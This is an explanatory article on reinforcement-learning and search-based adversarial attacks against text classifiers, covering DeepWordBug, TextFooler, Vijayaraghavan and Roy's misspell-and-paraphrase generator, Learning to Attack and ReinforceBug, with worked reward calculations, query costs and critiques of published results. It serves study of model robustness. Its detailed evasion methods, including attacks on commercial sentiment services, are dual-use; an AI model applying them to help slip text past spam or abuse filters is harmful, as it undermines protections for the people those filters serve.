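# Reinforcement-learning attacks on text classifiers with misspellings and paraphrases, and whether people still read the same label

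## How a classifier can be fooled by text that people still understand

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and tools that flag abusive messages or sort news by subject. An adversarial attack on a text classifier alters a text so that the model gives it the wrong label. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model and each change to the text a perturbation, whether it is a misspelling, a word swap or a paraphrase. Some attacks choose perturbations by fixed rules, while others learn to choose them by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher.

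A classifier trained to tell praise from complaint should label the film review "The plot was dull and the acting was terrible" as negative. An attacker might misspell it as "The plot was dulll and the acting was terrbile" or rephrase it as "The story dragged and nobody in it could act." Most readers of English would call all three versions negative. If the classifier labels either altered version positive, it has made a mistake that most readers would not make.

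A changed text fools a classifier only if the classifier changes its label and readers keep the original one. Running the classifier settles the first condition, but the second has to be tested with people. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" and "terrible" with "superb" will probably switch the classifier's label to positive, but the new label will be correct. Papers nonetheless tend to count a changed text as an adversarial example if the victim model labelled the original correctly and gives the new version a different label. Label preservation, which some papers call validity, means that people still give the changed text its original label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) measures this by comparing how accurately people classify the original and changed texts. If they are less accurate on the changed texts, a significant portion of those texts is invalid.

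### Film reviews and news items

Attacks on sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, often use film reviews from the website IMDB. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* contains 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. The reviews express strong opinions, which helps because readers would disagree about how to label a lukewarm review even before an attacker changed it.

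News categorisation sorts news items by topic. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built the usual test from the four largest classes of a collection called AG's corpus, keeping only each article's title and description. Each class has 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an earlier version of the same paper, lists the labels as World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

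An edit can probably change the correct label of a film review more easily than that of a news report, because the adjectives in a review often express the verdict. An editor could replace most of the adjectives in a football report and it would still belong in Sports.

### Why text is harder to alter unnoticed than an image

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can change thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see. In text, a reader can perceive every change, and replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* by changing one word in Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day, making it a winter's day. They also found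 a real attack that replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a description of a film. The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which was arguably correct.

An edit can also preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would do this. In sentiment classification, it is more common for the meaning to change while the label stays the same. For example, a complaint about the acting can become a complaint about the script and still be negative.

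There is also no agreed measure of the distance between two texts, so attackers approximate it with edit distance or a similarity proxy. Edit distance is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A similarity proxy is an automatic score that replaces a person's judgement of whether two texts mean the same. Neither is safe to rely on alone. For example, "now worth seeing" and "not worth seeing" have an edit distance of only one letter but opposite meanings.

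### What an attacker can change, and what comes back

Perturbations can change a text's characters, words or sentences. Character changes misspell words in ways that attackers hope people will still understand. Word changes mostly substitute synonyms, though some attacks insert or remove words. Sentence changes rephrase the text or add new material, and a paraphrase may share hardly any words with its source.

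Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the victim model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts, each counting as one query, and see the model's outputs. The output is often a label with a confidence score, such as "negative, 78%". The attacker can use the score to tell whether an edit that failed to flip the label still lowered the model's confidence in it. In the hard-label setting, the attacker receives only the label and so can't distinguish an edit that almost worked from one that did nothing. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) cites several attacks built for this harder setting, including TextHoaxer.

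### Two attacks that do no learning

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which first scores every word by how much the classifier's output depends on it. The simplest of its four scoring rules replaces the word with a marker meaning "unknown" and records how far the classifier's score drops. DeepWordBug then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping two adjacent letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one, so "Artist" may become "Artsit" or "Artst".

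A word-based classifier has a fixed dictionary and treats every string outside it as the same unknown word. Misspelling "terrible" as "terrbile" therefore in effect deletes the word for the classifier, while a person can still read it easily. Gao and colleagues argue that a misspelling will rarely match another real word, since there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. That argument is weaker for very short words.

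On AG's News, the attack cut the accuracy of a word-based neural network from 90.5% to 21.3%. A network that reads single characters, which might be expected to cope with typos, fell from 90.0% to 30.8%. But the attack could make 30 edits to each text, and an AG's News item in this experiment averages about 41 words. Because the attack substitutes one letter per word and doesn't check whether the label has already flipped, it misspells roughly three words in four. (Spam emails are much longer, so the same number of edits changes 16% of their words.) It is therefore puzzling that accuracy fell only to 89.3% when Gao and colleagues misspelt randomly chosen words, since 30 random picks out of 41 should hit most of the important words too.

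TextFooler works with synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, rank words by deleting each in turn and measuring how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label changes. Starting from the most influential word, the attack

- collects up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together;
- drops candidates that are a different part of speech;
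- tries each remaining candidate in the sentence and discards it if a similarity proxy for the whole sentence falls below a threshold;
- keeps, among candidates that flip the label, the one with the highest similarity, or, if none flips it, the one that lowers confidence most, and then moves on to the next word.

In one example, TextFooler changes "impossibly contrived situations" in a negative review to "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier then labels the review positive. Against a word-based network trained on IMDB, the attack cut accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words. Accuracy fell a little less, from 90.9% to 13.6%, for BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text before anyone adapts it to a task.

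TextFooler's ranking step matters a great deal. On AG's News, the attack left BERT with 12.5% accuracy, but when the same share of words was changed at random, accuracy stayed at 80.8%. This is a cleaner control than the one for DeepWordBug, because TextFooler changes only 22% of the words. TextFooler is still used to test defences, and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) includes it in its tests. However, Morris and colleagues report that independent raters later found that TextFooler's swaps often failed to preserve meaning, despite its similarity checks.

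### Why an attacker might train a policy

Image attacks usually follow a gradient, which measures how the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because nothing lies halfway between "dull" and "boring". An attacker with white-box access can partly get round this, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes an early method, HotFlip, that uses gradients to pick letters and words to change. A black-box attacker has no access to the victim model's gradients. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, give this as their reason for using reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished attempt.

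Search methods also need only a score. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, recombines those that come closest to fooling the classifier and mutates the results. Such methods are still competitive. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) report that, in the best case, their method cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack called BAE cut it to 27.6%. Their method changed almost twice as many words as BAE to do this.

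TextFooler starts a new search for each text. Against BERT, it needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so a thousand reviews would take more than a million. A learning attack makes its queries during training and stores what it found in a policy, a rule that gives each possible edit or next word a probability. The trained policy can then alter a new review with few or no further queries. Whether this takes fewer queries overall depends on how many texts the attacker has and whether edits that worked in training also work on new texts.

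### One step of training

The standard way to improve such a policy is an algorithm called REINFORCE. The policy draws an edit at random according to its current probabilities, and the attacker computes a reward, a number that says how good the resulting text was. REINFORCE then makes the drawn edit more likely in proportion to the reward. Most versions first subtract a baseline, a reference reward, so that only better-than-expected results get reinforced. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, set out the mathematics for programs that write captions, and it carries over unchanged. Suppose the policy holds a raw score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. One update then changes the score of option k by

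η × (r − b) × (d − p)

where η is the step size, r the reward, b the baseline, and p the current probability of option k. The term d is 1 if option k is the one the policy drew and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy has reached the word "terrible" and can leave it alone (probability 0.5), write "dreadful" (0.3) or write "terrbile" (0.2). It samples the misspelling. The victim model becomes less confident, and the reward is 0.9, against a baseline of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the score for the misspelling rises by 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.32. The scores for the other two options fall, by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for leaving the word alone and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for "dreadful". After the softmax, the new probabilities are about 0.29 for "terrbile", 0.43 for no change and 0.28 for "dreadful".

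Suppose the same misspelling had received a reward of only 0.3. With the baseline, the factor r − b is −0.2, and the probability of "terrbile" drops from 0.20 to about 0.16. Without the baseline, the factor would be +0.3 and the probability would rise to about 0.27, so the update would favor a poor edit merely because its reward was above zero. Over many draws such errors cancel, since better edits get larger pushes. The baseline makes the steps less erratic without changing their average direction. Rennie and colleagues prove this by showing that the baseline's average contribution equals b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. The proof requires only that the baseline does not depend on which option the policy drew.

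When an attack writes a whole text, the reward usually arrives at the end, and every choice gets the same r − b. A good swap in a text that failed overall becomes less likely along with everything else, so it takes many samples to tell the good choices from the bad. Rennie and colleagues use as the baseline the reward of the text that the current policy produces when it takes its most probable option at each step. Luo (2020) reports better results with a different baseline in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*.

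### Two ways to count success

Papers report an attack's outcome in two main ways. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds a version that passes its automatic checks and is mislabeled by the victim model. Relative accuracy fall is the drop in the victim model's accuracy divided by its accuracy before the attack. DeepWordBug cut accuracy on AG's News from 90.5% to 21.3%, a drop of 69 percentage points and a relative fall of 76%.

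The attack success rate can equal the relative fall in accuracy. TextFooler's drop from 89.8% to 0.3% is a relative fall of 99.7%, which is also the success rate that Jin and colleagues report. But the two can differ. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack rewrites all 100. The classifier now gets 72 of those 90 wrong, but 18 of the 72 rewrites fail the similarity check, so the attack success rate is 54 out of 90, or 60%. The classifier also happens to get 3 of the other 10 reviews right after rewriting. If the researchers measure accuracy on every rewrite, it is now 21%, and the relative fall is 69 out of 90, or 77%.

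An attack's success rate also depends on how strict the checks are. Alzantot and colleagues count an attack on a film review as a failure if it changes more than 20% of the words, and note that a looser limit would raise the success rate but lower the quality of the texts.

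## An attack that learns to misspell and paraphrase at once

Vijayaraghavan and Roy, at the MIT Media Lab, used reinforcement learning to train a program that can both misspell and replace words in the same sentence, whereas DeepWordBug only misspells them and TextFooler only replaces them. Their Adversarial Examples Generator, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2019, reads the original text and writes a new version from beginning to end instead of picking out words to edit, so in principle it can change anything.

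Vijayaraghavan and Roy assume an attacker who can submit any text to the victim model and see the probability it gives each label. The attack succeeds if the model chooses any wrong label. The attacker also has labelled texts of the same kind that were not used to train the victim model. They describe splitting each dataset into 60% for training the victim model, 30% for training the generator and 10% for testing. With IMDB's 50,000 reviews, the attacker would get 15,000 labelled reviews, probably more than most outsiders could easily collect.

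### Reading words and letters together

The generator has an encoder, which turns the original text into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which produces a new text from them. Both are recurrent networks, which process text one unit at a time and carry a running state forward.

The encoder adds information from the letters to each word's vector, so a rare or misspelt word still gets a usable representation. An encoder that used only whole words would represent every unfamiliar string the same way, which is the weakness DeepWordBug exploits. For "good" in "movie was good", the encoder computes two attention averages, which are weighted averages whose weights come from a small trained network. One covers the letters inside the word and the other covers all the letters outside it. The encoder then merges both with the vector for "good".

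The encoder then condenses the whole text into a single summary vector, an attention-weighted average over the words. If "movie", "was" and "good" had weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the summary vector would consist mostly of "good". Vijayaraghavan and Roy train this vector to reproduce the victim model's predictions. This training is meant to identify the words worth changing, because a word that matters to the prediction should get a large weight. The imitation of the victim model is only one layer of the generator, whereas some earlier attacks on image classifiers trained a complete imitation and crafted their adversarial examples on that. The training signal from the imitation does not run back through the whole encoder, which presumably leaves the rest of it free to represent the text for rewriting.

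DeepWordBug and TextFooler rank words by querying the victim model about each word of each new text. The summary vector needs such queries only during training, but its ranking is less direct. Two classifiers can agree on almost every label while relying on different words, and the largest weights would then fall on the wrong words.

### Writing a word, then spelling it

The decoder works on two levels. At each step, the word-level network has a state that reflects what it has written so far, together with an attention average over the parts of the original that bear on the next word. A further small network combines these with the summary vector to produce the perturbation vector:

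v = f(s, c, S)

Here s is the word-level state, c the attention average for this step, S the summary vector and f the small network. The perturbation vector indicates whether this is a good place for a change, and the decoder uses it to choose both the word and its spelling.

The word-level network can choose only from a fixed vocabulary, which can't hold every possible misspelling, so a letter-level network spells out each word, with or without a mistake. It receives the word-level state, the attention average, the perturbation vector and an attention average over the original's letters only once, before the first letter, and doesn't attend to the original again while spelling the word.

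Vijayaraghavan and Roy illustrate this with the text "movie was good" and the target "film is gud". At the word level, the correct outputs are "film", "is" and, for "gud", a marker that means "not in the vocabulary". At the letter level, they are f-i-l-m, i-s and g-u-d, each followed by an end-of-word sign. The training loss for each correct output is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gave it. If the word-level network gave "film" a probability of 0.25, that word would add 1.39 to the loss, and at 0.5 it would add 0.69. The total loss is the sum over both levels.

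Even this three-word example changes the tense. That doesn't affect whether a film review is positive, but it shows how loosely a "paraphrase" can follow its source.

### Learning to paraphrase before learning to attack

A generator that started reinforcement learning from random weights would write gibberish. All of its attempts would earn similarly poor rewards, so it would learn little from them. Vijayaraghavan and Roy therefore pretrained their generator on ordinary paraphrases. They sampled 5 million pairs from three collections: ParaNMT-50M (built with machine translation), Quora question pairs, and Twitter paraphrases. They then inserted, deleted or replaced random letters in up to 10% of a text's words, and added some pairs that differed only in spelling.

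The 10% limit applies only to misspellings in the pretraining data. A paraphrase could differ from its source in every word, and Vijayaraghavan and Roy set no fixed limit on how much the finished generator may change a text. Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug was limited to 30 edits.

Pretraining uses teacher forcing, in which the generator predicts the third word from the correct first two, even if it would have written different ones. In use, it has to continue from its own words, so one early mistake can lead to others. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) describes this problem in programs that summarise news articles. Reinforcement learning helps because the program trains on text it wrote itself. A more basic reason for Vijayaraghavan and Roy's second stage of training is that a sentence has many valid paraphrases, and the pretraining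 data doesn't indicate which of them would fool a particular classifier.

### Three scores in one reward

In the second stage, the generator rewrites a text and receives the reward

r = 1 × R_A + 0.5 × R_S + 0.25 × R_L

where R_A measures how well the text fools the victim model, R_S how close it is in meaning to the original, and R_L how close it is in spelling. Vijayaraghavan and Roy set the three weights using held-out data. Because the terms are simply summed, a gain in one can make up for a loss in another.

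The first term is R_A = 1 − P, where P is the probability the victim model gives to the true label. If the model's confidence that a positive review is positive falls from 90% to 30%, R_A rises from 0.1 to 0.7. With two labels, the classification flips when P drops below 0.5, but R_A keeps rising as P falls further. The generator can therefore gain from changing a text more than the attack requires, unless the loss in the other two scores outweighs the gain.

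The meaning score follows an idea from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to train a paraphrase generator by reinforcement learning and needed a way to grade its output. Counting shared words works badly for this. "What is the distance between Sun and Earth" is a good paraphrase of "how far is Earth from Sun", but it would score poorly if the reference answer happened to be "how many miles is it from Earth to Sun". Li and colleagues instead trained a second network, the evaluator, on pairs of sentences. In the simpler of their two methods, the evaluator sees both real paraphrases and pairs that don't match, and its loss is

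−log M(X, Y) − log(1 − M(X, Y⁻))

where M is the evaluator's score between 0 and 1, Y a true paraphrase of X, and Y⁻ a sentence that isn't one. The loss is small when true pairs score near 1 and false pairs near 0. Their evaluator represented sentences as word vectors, which would handle misspellings badly. Vijayaraghavan and Roy built their matching network on characters.

The spelling score comes from *Zeroshot Multimodal Named Entity Disambiguation for Noisy Social Media Posts* (Moon, Neves and Carvalho, 2018), a paper on working out whom a Snapchat caption refers to when it contains something like "juuustin". Moon and colleagues trained a network they called Deep Levenshtein, after Levenshtein distance, another name for edit distance. The network turns each of two strings into a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1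 for the same direction. Adding 1 to the cosine and halving the result gives a similarity between 0 and 1, so a cosine of 0.8 becomes a similarity of 0.9. Moon and colleagues made millions of training pairs by corrupting strings to varying degrees, and trained the network to match a similarity based on the real edit distance.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy rebuilt this network and added nicknames, abbreviations and alternative notations to its training data so that it would also rate these variants as similar, which an ordinary edit distance cannot do. R_L must be a similarity, as it is for Moon and colleagues, although Vijayaraghavan and Roy at one point describe it as an approximate distance. If it were a distance, the reward would rise with every additional change.

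R_S and R_L can conflict. Turning "good" into "gud" takes two single-letter edits, while turning "movie" into "film" takes five, as many as if the words shared no letters, although the meaning is the same. The spelling term therefore favours typos over paraphrases. Its weight is half that of the meaning term, which leaves the attack some room to use both typos and paraphrases.

### Rewarding a sample that beats the greedy text

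For the second stage, Vijayaraghavan and Roy use the self-critical training of Rennie and colleagues. The generator writes two versions of each original. It draws the sampled text at random according to its current probabilities, and produces the greedy text by taking the most probable option at every step. The greedy text's reward serves as the baseline. Training makes the sampled text's words more likely if it has a higher reward than the baseline, and less likely if it has a lower one.

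Suppose the original is "movie was good", with the true label positive, and the two versions score as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Version | P (positive) | R_A | R_S | R_L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: "film is good" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Sampled: "film is gud" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 1.15 |

The sampled text gains 0.50 on R_A and loses 0.03 on meaning and 0.02 on spelling after weighting, which leaves it 0.45 ahead.

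Suppose the generator gives "good" a probability of 0.7, "gud" 0.2 and "great" 0.1 after "film is", with word and spelling treated as a single choice. With a step size of 1, the raw score of "gud" rises by 0.45 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36, while "good" loses 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 and "great" loses 0.045. The new probabilities are about 0.32 for "gud", 0.57 for "good" and 0.11 for "great". The real training used a learning rate of 0.01 and adjusted the network's weights rather than these scores, so its steps were much smaller.

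Rennie and colleagues chose this baseline because it needs no second network to estimate the expected reward, and because the greedy text is what the program will produce in use. In captioning, the baseline requires one extra run of the program. A black-box attack also requires an extra query, since the victim model has to score both versions.

The same 0.45 also reinforces "film" and "is", although neither word helped beat the greedy text. Li and colleagues addressed this by completing each partial sentence several times and averaging the evaluator's scores, which gives each word its own estimate. In an attack, each completion would require another query. Rennie and colleagues also tried a word-by-word baseline and saw no significant gain, but they were generating captions, which are far shorter than film reviews.

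### A formula that rewards the wrong text

The loss that Vijayaraghavan and Roy print as their equation 7 differs from this procedure. With y′ for the sampled text and ŷ for the greedy one, it reads

J = −Σ (r(y′) − r(ŷ)) log p(ŷ_j | earlier words of ŷ, h)

where h is the encoded original and the sum runs over the words. The probability in the logarithm is that of the greedy text. In the derivation by Rennie and colleagues, it is that of the sampled text:

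J = −Σ (r(y′) − r(ŷ)) log p(y′_j | earlier words of y′, h)

Paulus and colleagues write the loss in this second form as well.

In the example, the printed version would raise "good" from 0.70 to about 0.74 and lower "gud" from 0.20 to 0.17, although "gud" earned the higher reward. If the sample had done worse than the greedy text, the printed version would have made the greedy text less likely. The logarithm in the printed version doesn't include the sampled words, so the update couldn't reinforce whichever edit had worked.

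The printed loss is most likely a misprint. Vijayaraghavan and Roy describe the usual procedure in words and cite Rennie and colleagues for it. Their reinforcement learning stage also greatly strengthened the attack, which would be hard to explain if they had trained with the loss as printed. Anyone reimplementing the generator should use the sampled text.

### How far accuracy fell

Vijayaraghavan and Roy attacked a word-based network on IMDB and a character-based network on AG's News. Their generator cut accuracy on IMDB from 89.95% to 18.5%. Accuracy on AG's News started at 89.11% and fell by a relative 72.16%, which implies a final accuracy of about 24.8%.

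| Attack | Relative accuracy fall, IMDB | Relative accuracy fall, AG's News |
|---|---|---|
| Random change to a word | 2.46% | 9.64% |
| Translation into German and back | 25.38% | 22.45% |
| Generator without reinforcement learning | 38.05% | 33.58% |
| DeepWordBug | 68.73% | 65.80% |
| Full generator | 79.43% | 72.16% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for roughly half of the attack's effect. The pretrained generator alone would lower the IMDB classifier's accuracy to about 56%. It still lowered accuracy more than translating the reviews into German and back did. Vijayaraghavan and Roy attribute this difference to the generator's misspellings. They may be right, but the two methods also paraphrase differently.

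The lead over DeepWordBug is harder to interpret. On IMDB, DeepWordBug left the classifier with 28.13% accuracy, about ten percentage points more than the generator did. But Vijayaraghavan and Roy don't report how much of each text either attack changed, and an attack that is allowed to change more should fool the classifier more often. On AG's News, their figure for DeepWordBug is the same 65.80% that Gao and colleagues had published for their own character-based network. Vijayaraghavan and Roy probably copied it, in which case the two attacks were tested on separately trained classifiers.

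The random control's result is also odd. The control is described as changing a single word, yet it lowered accuracy on AG's News by 9.64%. Gao and colleagues made up to 30 random letter substitutions per text on the same dataset, and accuracy fell by only 8.36%.

These figures are all relative drops in accuracy on the rewritten texts, and no similarity check rejected bad rewrites, so they are not attack success rates. Vijayaraghavan and Roy asked crowd workers to relabel a sample of the successful texts, but the accuracy figures still include any rewrite that changed the correct label.

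### Which parts of the generator mattered

Vijayaraghavan and Roy also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. Without the perturbation vector, the relative fall shrank from 79.43% to 71.45% on IMDB and from 72.16% to 65.91% on AG's News. With a decoder that wrote only letters, the fall was 73.5% on IMDB and 68.64% on AG's News. They conclude that the two-level decoder helps the generator target specific words.

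Both parts seem to help, but far less than reinforcement learning, whose removal weakened the attack by about 41 points on IMDB and 39 on AG's News. The 71.45% may come from the wrong calculation, because it exactly equals the full generator's fall in percentage points, from 89.95% to 18.5%, though the match could also be a coincidence.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy tested the reward weights only informally, by setting one weight near 1 and the other two near 0 and looking at what the generator did to a news item. When the weight for fooling the classifier was near 1, the text began to drift from the original, though not completely, and they credit the pretraining with limiting the drift. They report no accuracy figures for different weights, so it isn't known how much the similarity terms weaken the attack.

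Paulus and colleagues guarded against drift more directly. During reinforcement learning, they trained on a weighted mix of the reinforcement loss and the ordinary prediction loss, because a program can raise its score without writing more readable text. Vijayaraghavan and Roy describe no such mix, so after pretraining their method has only the two similarity scores to limit drift.

### Two small victim models

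The IMDB victim model follows a design from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014). It slides filters over short windows of words and keeps only each filter's highest value across the text. If "terrible acting" produces a filter's highest value, one misspelling in that phrase can remove it, and the model keeps the filter's next-highest value instead.

The AG's News victim model is the character-based network of Zhang and colleagues, which has nine layers and reads up to 1,014 characters. Even in 2015, it was less accurate on this task than a simple model that counts short word sequences. Zhang and colleagues got an error rate of 7.64% from the simple model, while none of their character-based networks got below 9.5%. One of the smaller networks had an error rate of 10.89%, which matches the 89.11% accuracy that Vijayaraghavan and Roy list. They also list the standard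 training sets of 25,000 reviews and 120,000 news items, which don't fit a 60-30-10 split, so it's unclear exactly which data the victim models were trained on.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy conclude that character-based classifiers resist attacks better, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task, because their character-based classifier sorted news and their word-based one judged film reviews. Gao and colleagues provide better evidence for the same conclusion, since they attacked both kinds of network on the same eight datasets. With the best scoring rule for each network, their DeepWordBug attack caused an average relative fall in accuracy of 68% for the word-based network and 49% for the character-based one.

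Vijayaraghavan and Roy don't test whether texts written to fool one classifier also fool another. Gao and colleagues tested this for DeepWordBug and found that its misspellings cut the accuracy of other word-based networks from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. A generator trained against one victim model might transfer less well, because both its summary vector and its reward depend on that model's predictions.

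The number of queries is also missing. Self-critical training needs at least two queries per text, so one pass over 15,000 reviews would take at least 30,000. TextFooler used about 30,000 to attack BERT on just 26 reviews. If a few dozen passes are enough, the generator would need fewer queries than TextFooler for an attacker altering a few thousand reviews, but not for one altering a handful.

Finally, the attack needs the victim model's prediction scores. If the attacker saw only labels, R_A could only be 0 or 1 and would cancel out whenever the sampled and greedy texts received the same label. The update would then depend entirely on the similarity scores, which are highest for an exact copy. Early in training, when few rewrites flip the label, the generator would mostly learn to copy the text unchanged.

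## Attacks that learn which word to change and how

Vijayaraghavan and Roy's generator writes a whole new text, but other reinforcement-learning attacks edit the original one word at a time. At each step, the policy chooses a word and then how to change it. DeepWordBug and TextFooler make both choices by fixed rules. A policy that edits single words has much less to learn than a generator, and it leaves most of the text unchanged.

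### Two kinds of probability list

Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) built a simple attack of this kind in *Learning to Attack*. For a text of m words, their policy has a list of m probabilities that governs which words to change. It also has a list for each word, with one probability per available substitute. At the start, each word has probability 1/m, and each of a word's n substitutes has probability 1/n.

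The attack works in rounds. It draws up to a quarter of the words, draws a substitute for each, and makes the substitutions one after another, submitting the text to the victim model every time. If one of these versions gets a wrong label, the attack stops. Otherwise, each substitution receives the reward

r_t = P(true label | original text) − P(true label | text after t substitutions)

and the attack updates both kinds of list with REINFORCE before starting again from the original text.

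For example, an attack might change three words per round in the 12-word complaint "The plot was dull and the acting was terrible from the start". The first round has a 45% chance of including "dull" or "terrible". If the classifier starts out 95% confident that the sentence is negative, replacing "dull" with "slow" might lower this to 70%. Replacing "start" with "outset" might then leave it at 70%, and replacing "plot" with "story" might raise it to 72%. The three rewards would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.23. In REINFORCE, the credit for each substitution is its own reward plus a discounted share of the later ones. With Zang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.4, the credits would be 0.39, 0.34 and 0.23.

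"Outset" had no effect, but it gets almost as much credit as "slow" because the reward compares each text with the original, not with the previous version. The update also has no baseline, so even "story", which made the classifier more confident, becomes more likely to be chosen. Over many rounds, "slow" would become more likely than "outset", since "outset" gets credit only alongside a useful change. But the attack often submits fewer than a hundred texts per original, which gives such errors little chance to average out.

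This reward doesn't measure whether a substitute keeps the meaning. If the substitutes for "dull" included "gripping", the policy would soon favour it, since few words would lower the classifier's confidence further. The attack relies entirely on its substitute lists to keep the meaning, and Zang and colleagues took these from three older attacks. One list contains words with similar vectors, another has synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and the third matches words by their sememes, the small units of meaning that linguists break words into. All three lists exist before the attack starts, and the policy cannot learn that a substitute is wrong for a particular sentence.

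### How many queries the policy saved

Zang and colleagues compared their policy with the search methods that had originally used each list of substitutes, so the policy and the search methods had the same options. The victim models included two large pretrained language models, ALBERT on SST-2 (single sentences labelled positive or negative) and XLNet on AG's News, as well as Microsoft's commercial sentiment service. Before the attack, ALBERT and XLNet were both about 94.5% accurate, while Microsoft's service labelled only 71.61% of the SST-2 sentences correctly.

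| Substitutes and older search | SST-2 (ALBERT) | AG's News (XLNet) | SST-2 (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, genetic algorithm | 366 → 84 | 640 → 78 | 28 → 18 |
| WordNet synonyms, greedy search | 101 → 93 | 173 → 153 | 100 → 58 |
| Sememes, particle swarm | 178 → 81 | 212 → 93 | 65 → 54 |

Each cell gives the average number of queries per text, first for the older search and then for the policy. On AG's News, the policy uses less than an eighth as many queries as the genetic algorithm, but only about 11% fewer than the greedy search. Genetic algorithms use many queries to maintain a population of candidate texts, so they are easy to beat on this measure.

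Zang and colleagues also report a higher success rate than the older searches against every victim model. They plot success against the number of queries allowed, up to 1,000 for the language models and 300 for the commercial services, and every method does badly when the limit is very low. Microsoft's service took about a second to answer each query and cost about $0.20 per 100 queries at the time, so altering a sentence with 18 queries cost less than four cents.

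### When the classifier returns only a label

In the hard-label setting, the attacker can't compute this reward. Zang and colleagues instead give every failed substitution a reward of −1, so the policy becomes less likely to try it again. Discounting makes the penalty larger for early substitutions than for late ones (up to 1.67 versus 1), although nothing suggests that the early ones were worse.

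Because this signal is so weak, the attack needs a better starting point than equal probabilities. A text that fools one classifier often fools another, so Zang and colleagues first train a policy against a stand-in classifier, BERT, whose confidence scores they can see. The original lists apply only to a single text, so the policy replaces them with two parts that work on any text: a small network that predicts which words are worth changing, and one list of substitute probabilities for each word in the vocabulary. If replacing "dull" with "slow" often misled BERT, the attack will try that change early against the real target.

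With this head start, the policy's label-only attack needed an average of 70 queries on SST-2 with the word-vector list, compared with 299 for the genetic search, and 51 with the sememe list, compared with 159 for the particle-swarm search. Both searches had been adapted to work from labels. On AG's News, the policy needed 55 queries to the genetic search's 557, and 57 to the swarm's 117. Its advantage was less clear against MeaningCloud, a second commercial sentiment service. With word vectors, the policy used 34 queries and the genetic search 29, while with sememes the policy used 33 and the swarm 49.

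Most of these counts are lower than those for attacks that could see confidence scores, which is odd. The head start might explain this for the policy, but the two older searches had no head start, and their counts against the language models also fell. Perhaps the averages cover only successful attacks, in which case a weaker attack's average would leave out the hardest texts.

Researchers still build attacks that learn about one text at a time. *PivotAttack* (2026), which also has access only to the classifier's labels, uses a multi-armed bandit, a method for dividing a limited number of tries among options whose rewards are unknown. The bandit searches for pivot words, a set of words that usually keeps the label the same even if the rest of the text changes. The attack then replaces the pivot words with synonyms.

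### One policy for a whole collection of texts

*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) trains a policy on many texts at once. The policy's input is a list of influential words from the whole collection, not any single text. When the policy edits a word, the edit applies to every text that contains the word and doesn't yet fool the classifier.

To make the list, Sabir and colleagues take the most frequent words, delete each one from the texts it appears in, and average the relative change in the classifier's score. They keep every word whose average is above zero. The formula ignores whether the score rose or fell, so almost any word would pass. The result is probably little more than a list of common words.

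For each word, the policy chooses from 14 operations and then picks one of the replacements that the operation offers. They include

- lookalike characters, as in "so1id" for "solid";
- typing errors, such as "stanard" for "standard" or "n3early" for "nearly";
- letters whose computer codes differ by a single bit, which turns "clearly" into "glearly";
- synonyms, though one of the examples replaces "control" with "dominance";
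- an added word that often appears in similar contexts, as when "like" becomes "such like";
- changes of format, such as "8" for "eight" or "wed" for "Wednesday".

The finished attacks used synonyms and added words most often, and typing errors moderately often. The policy rarely chose lookalike characters, which Sabir and colleagues attribute to the small number of replacements available.

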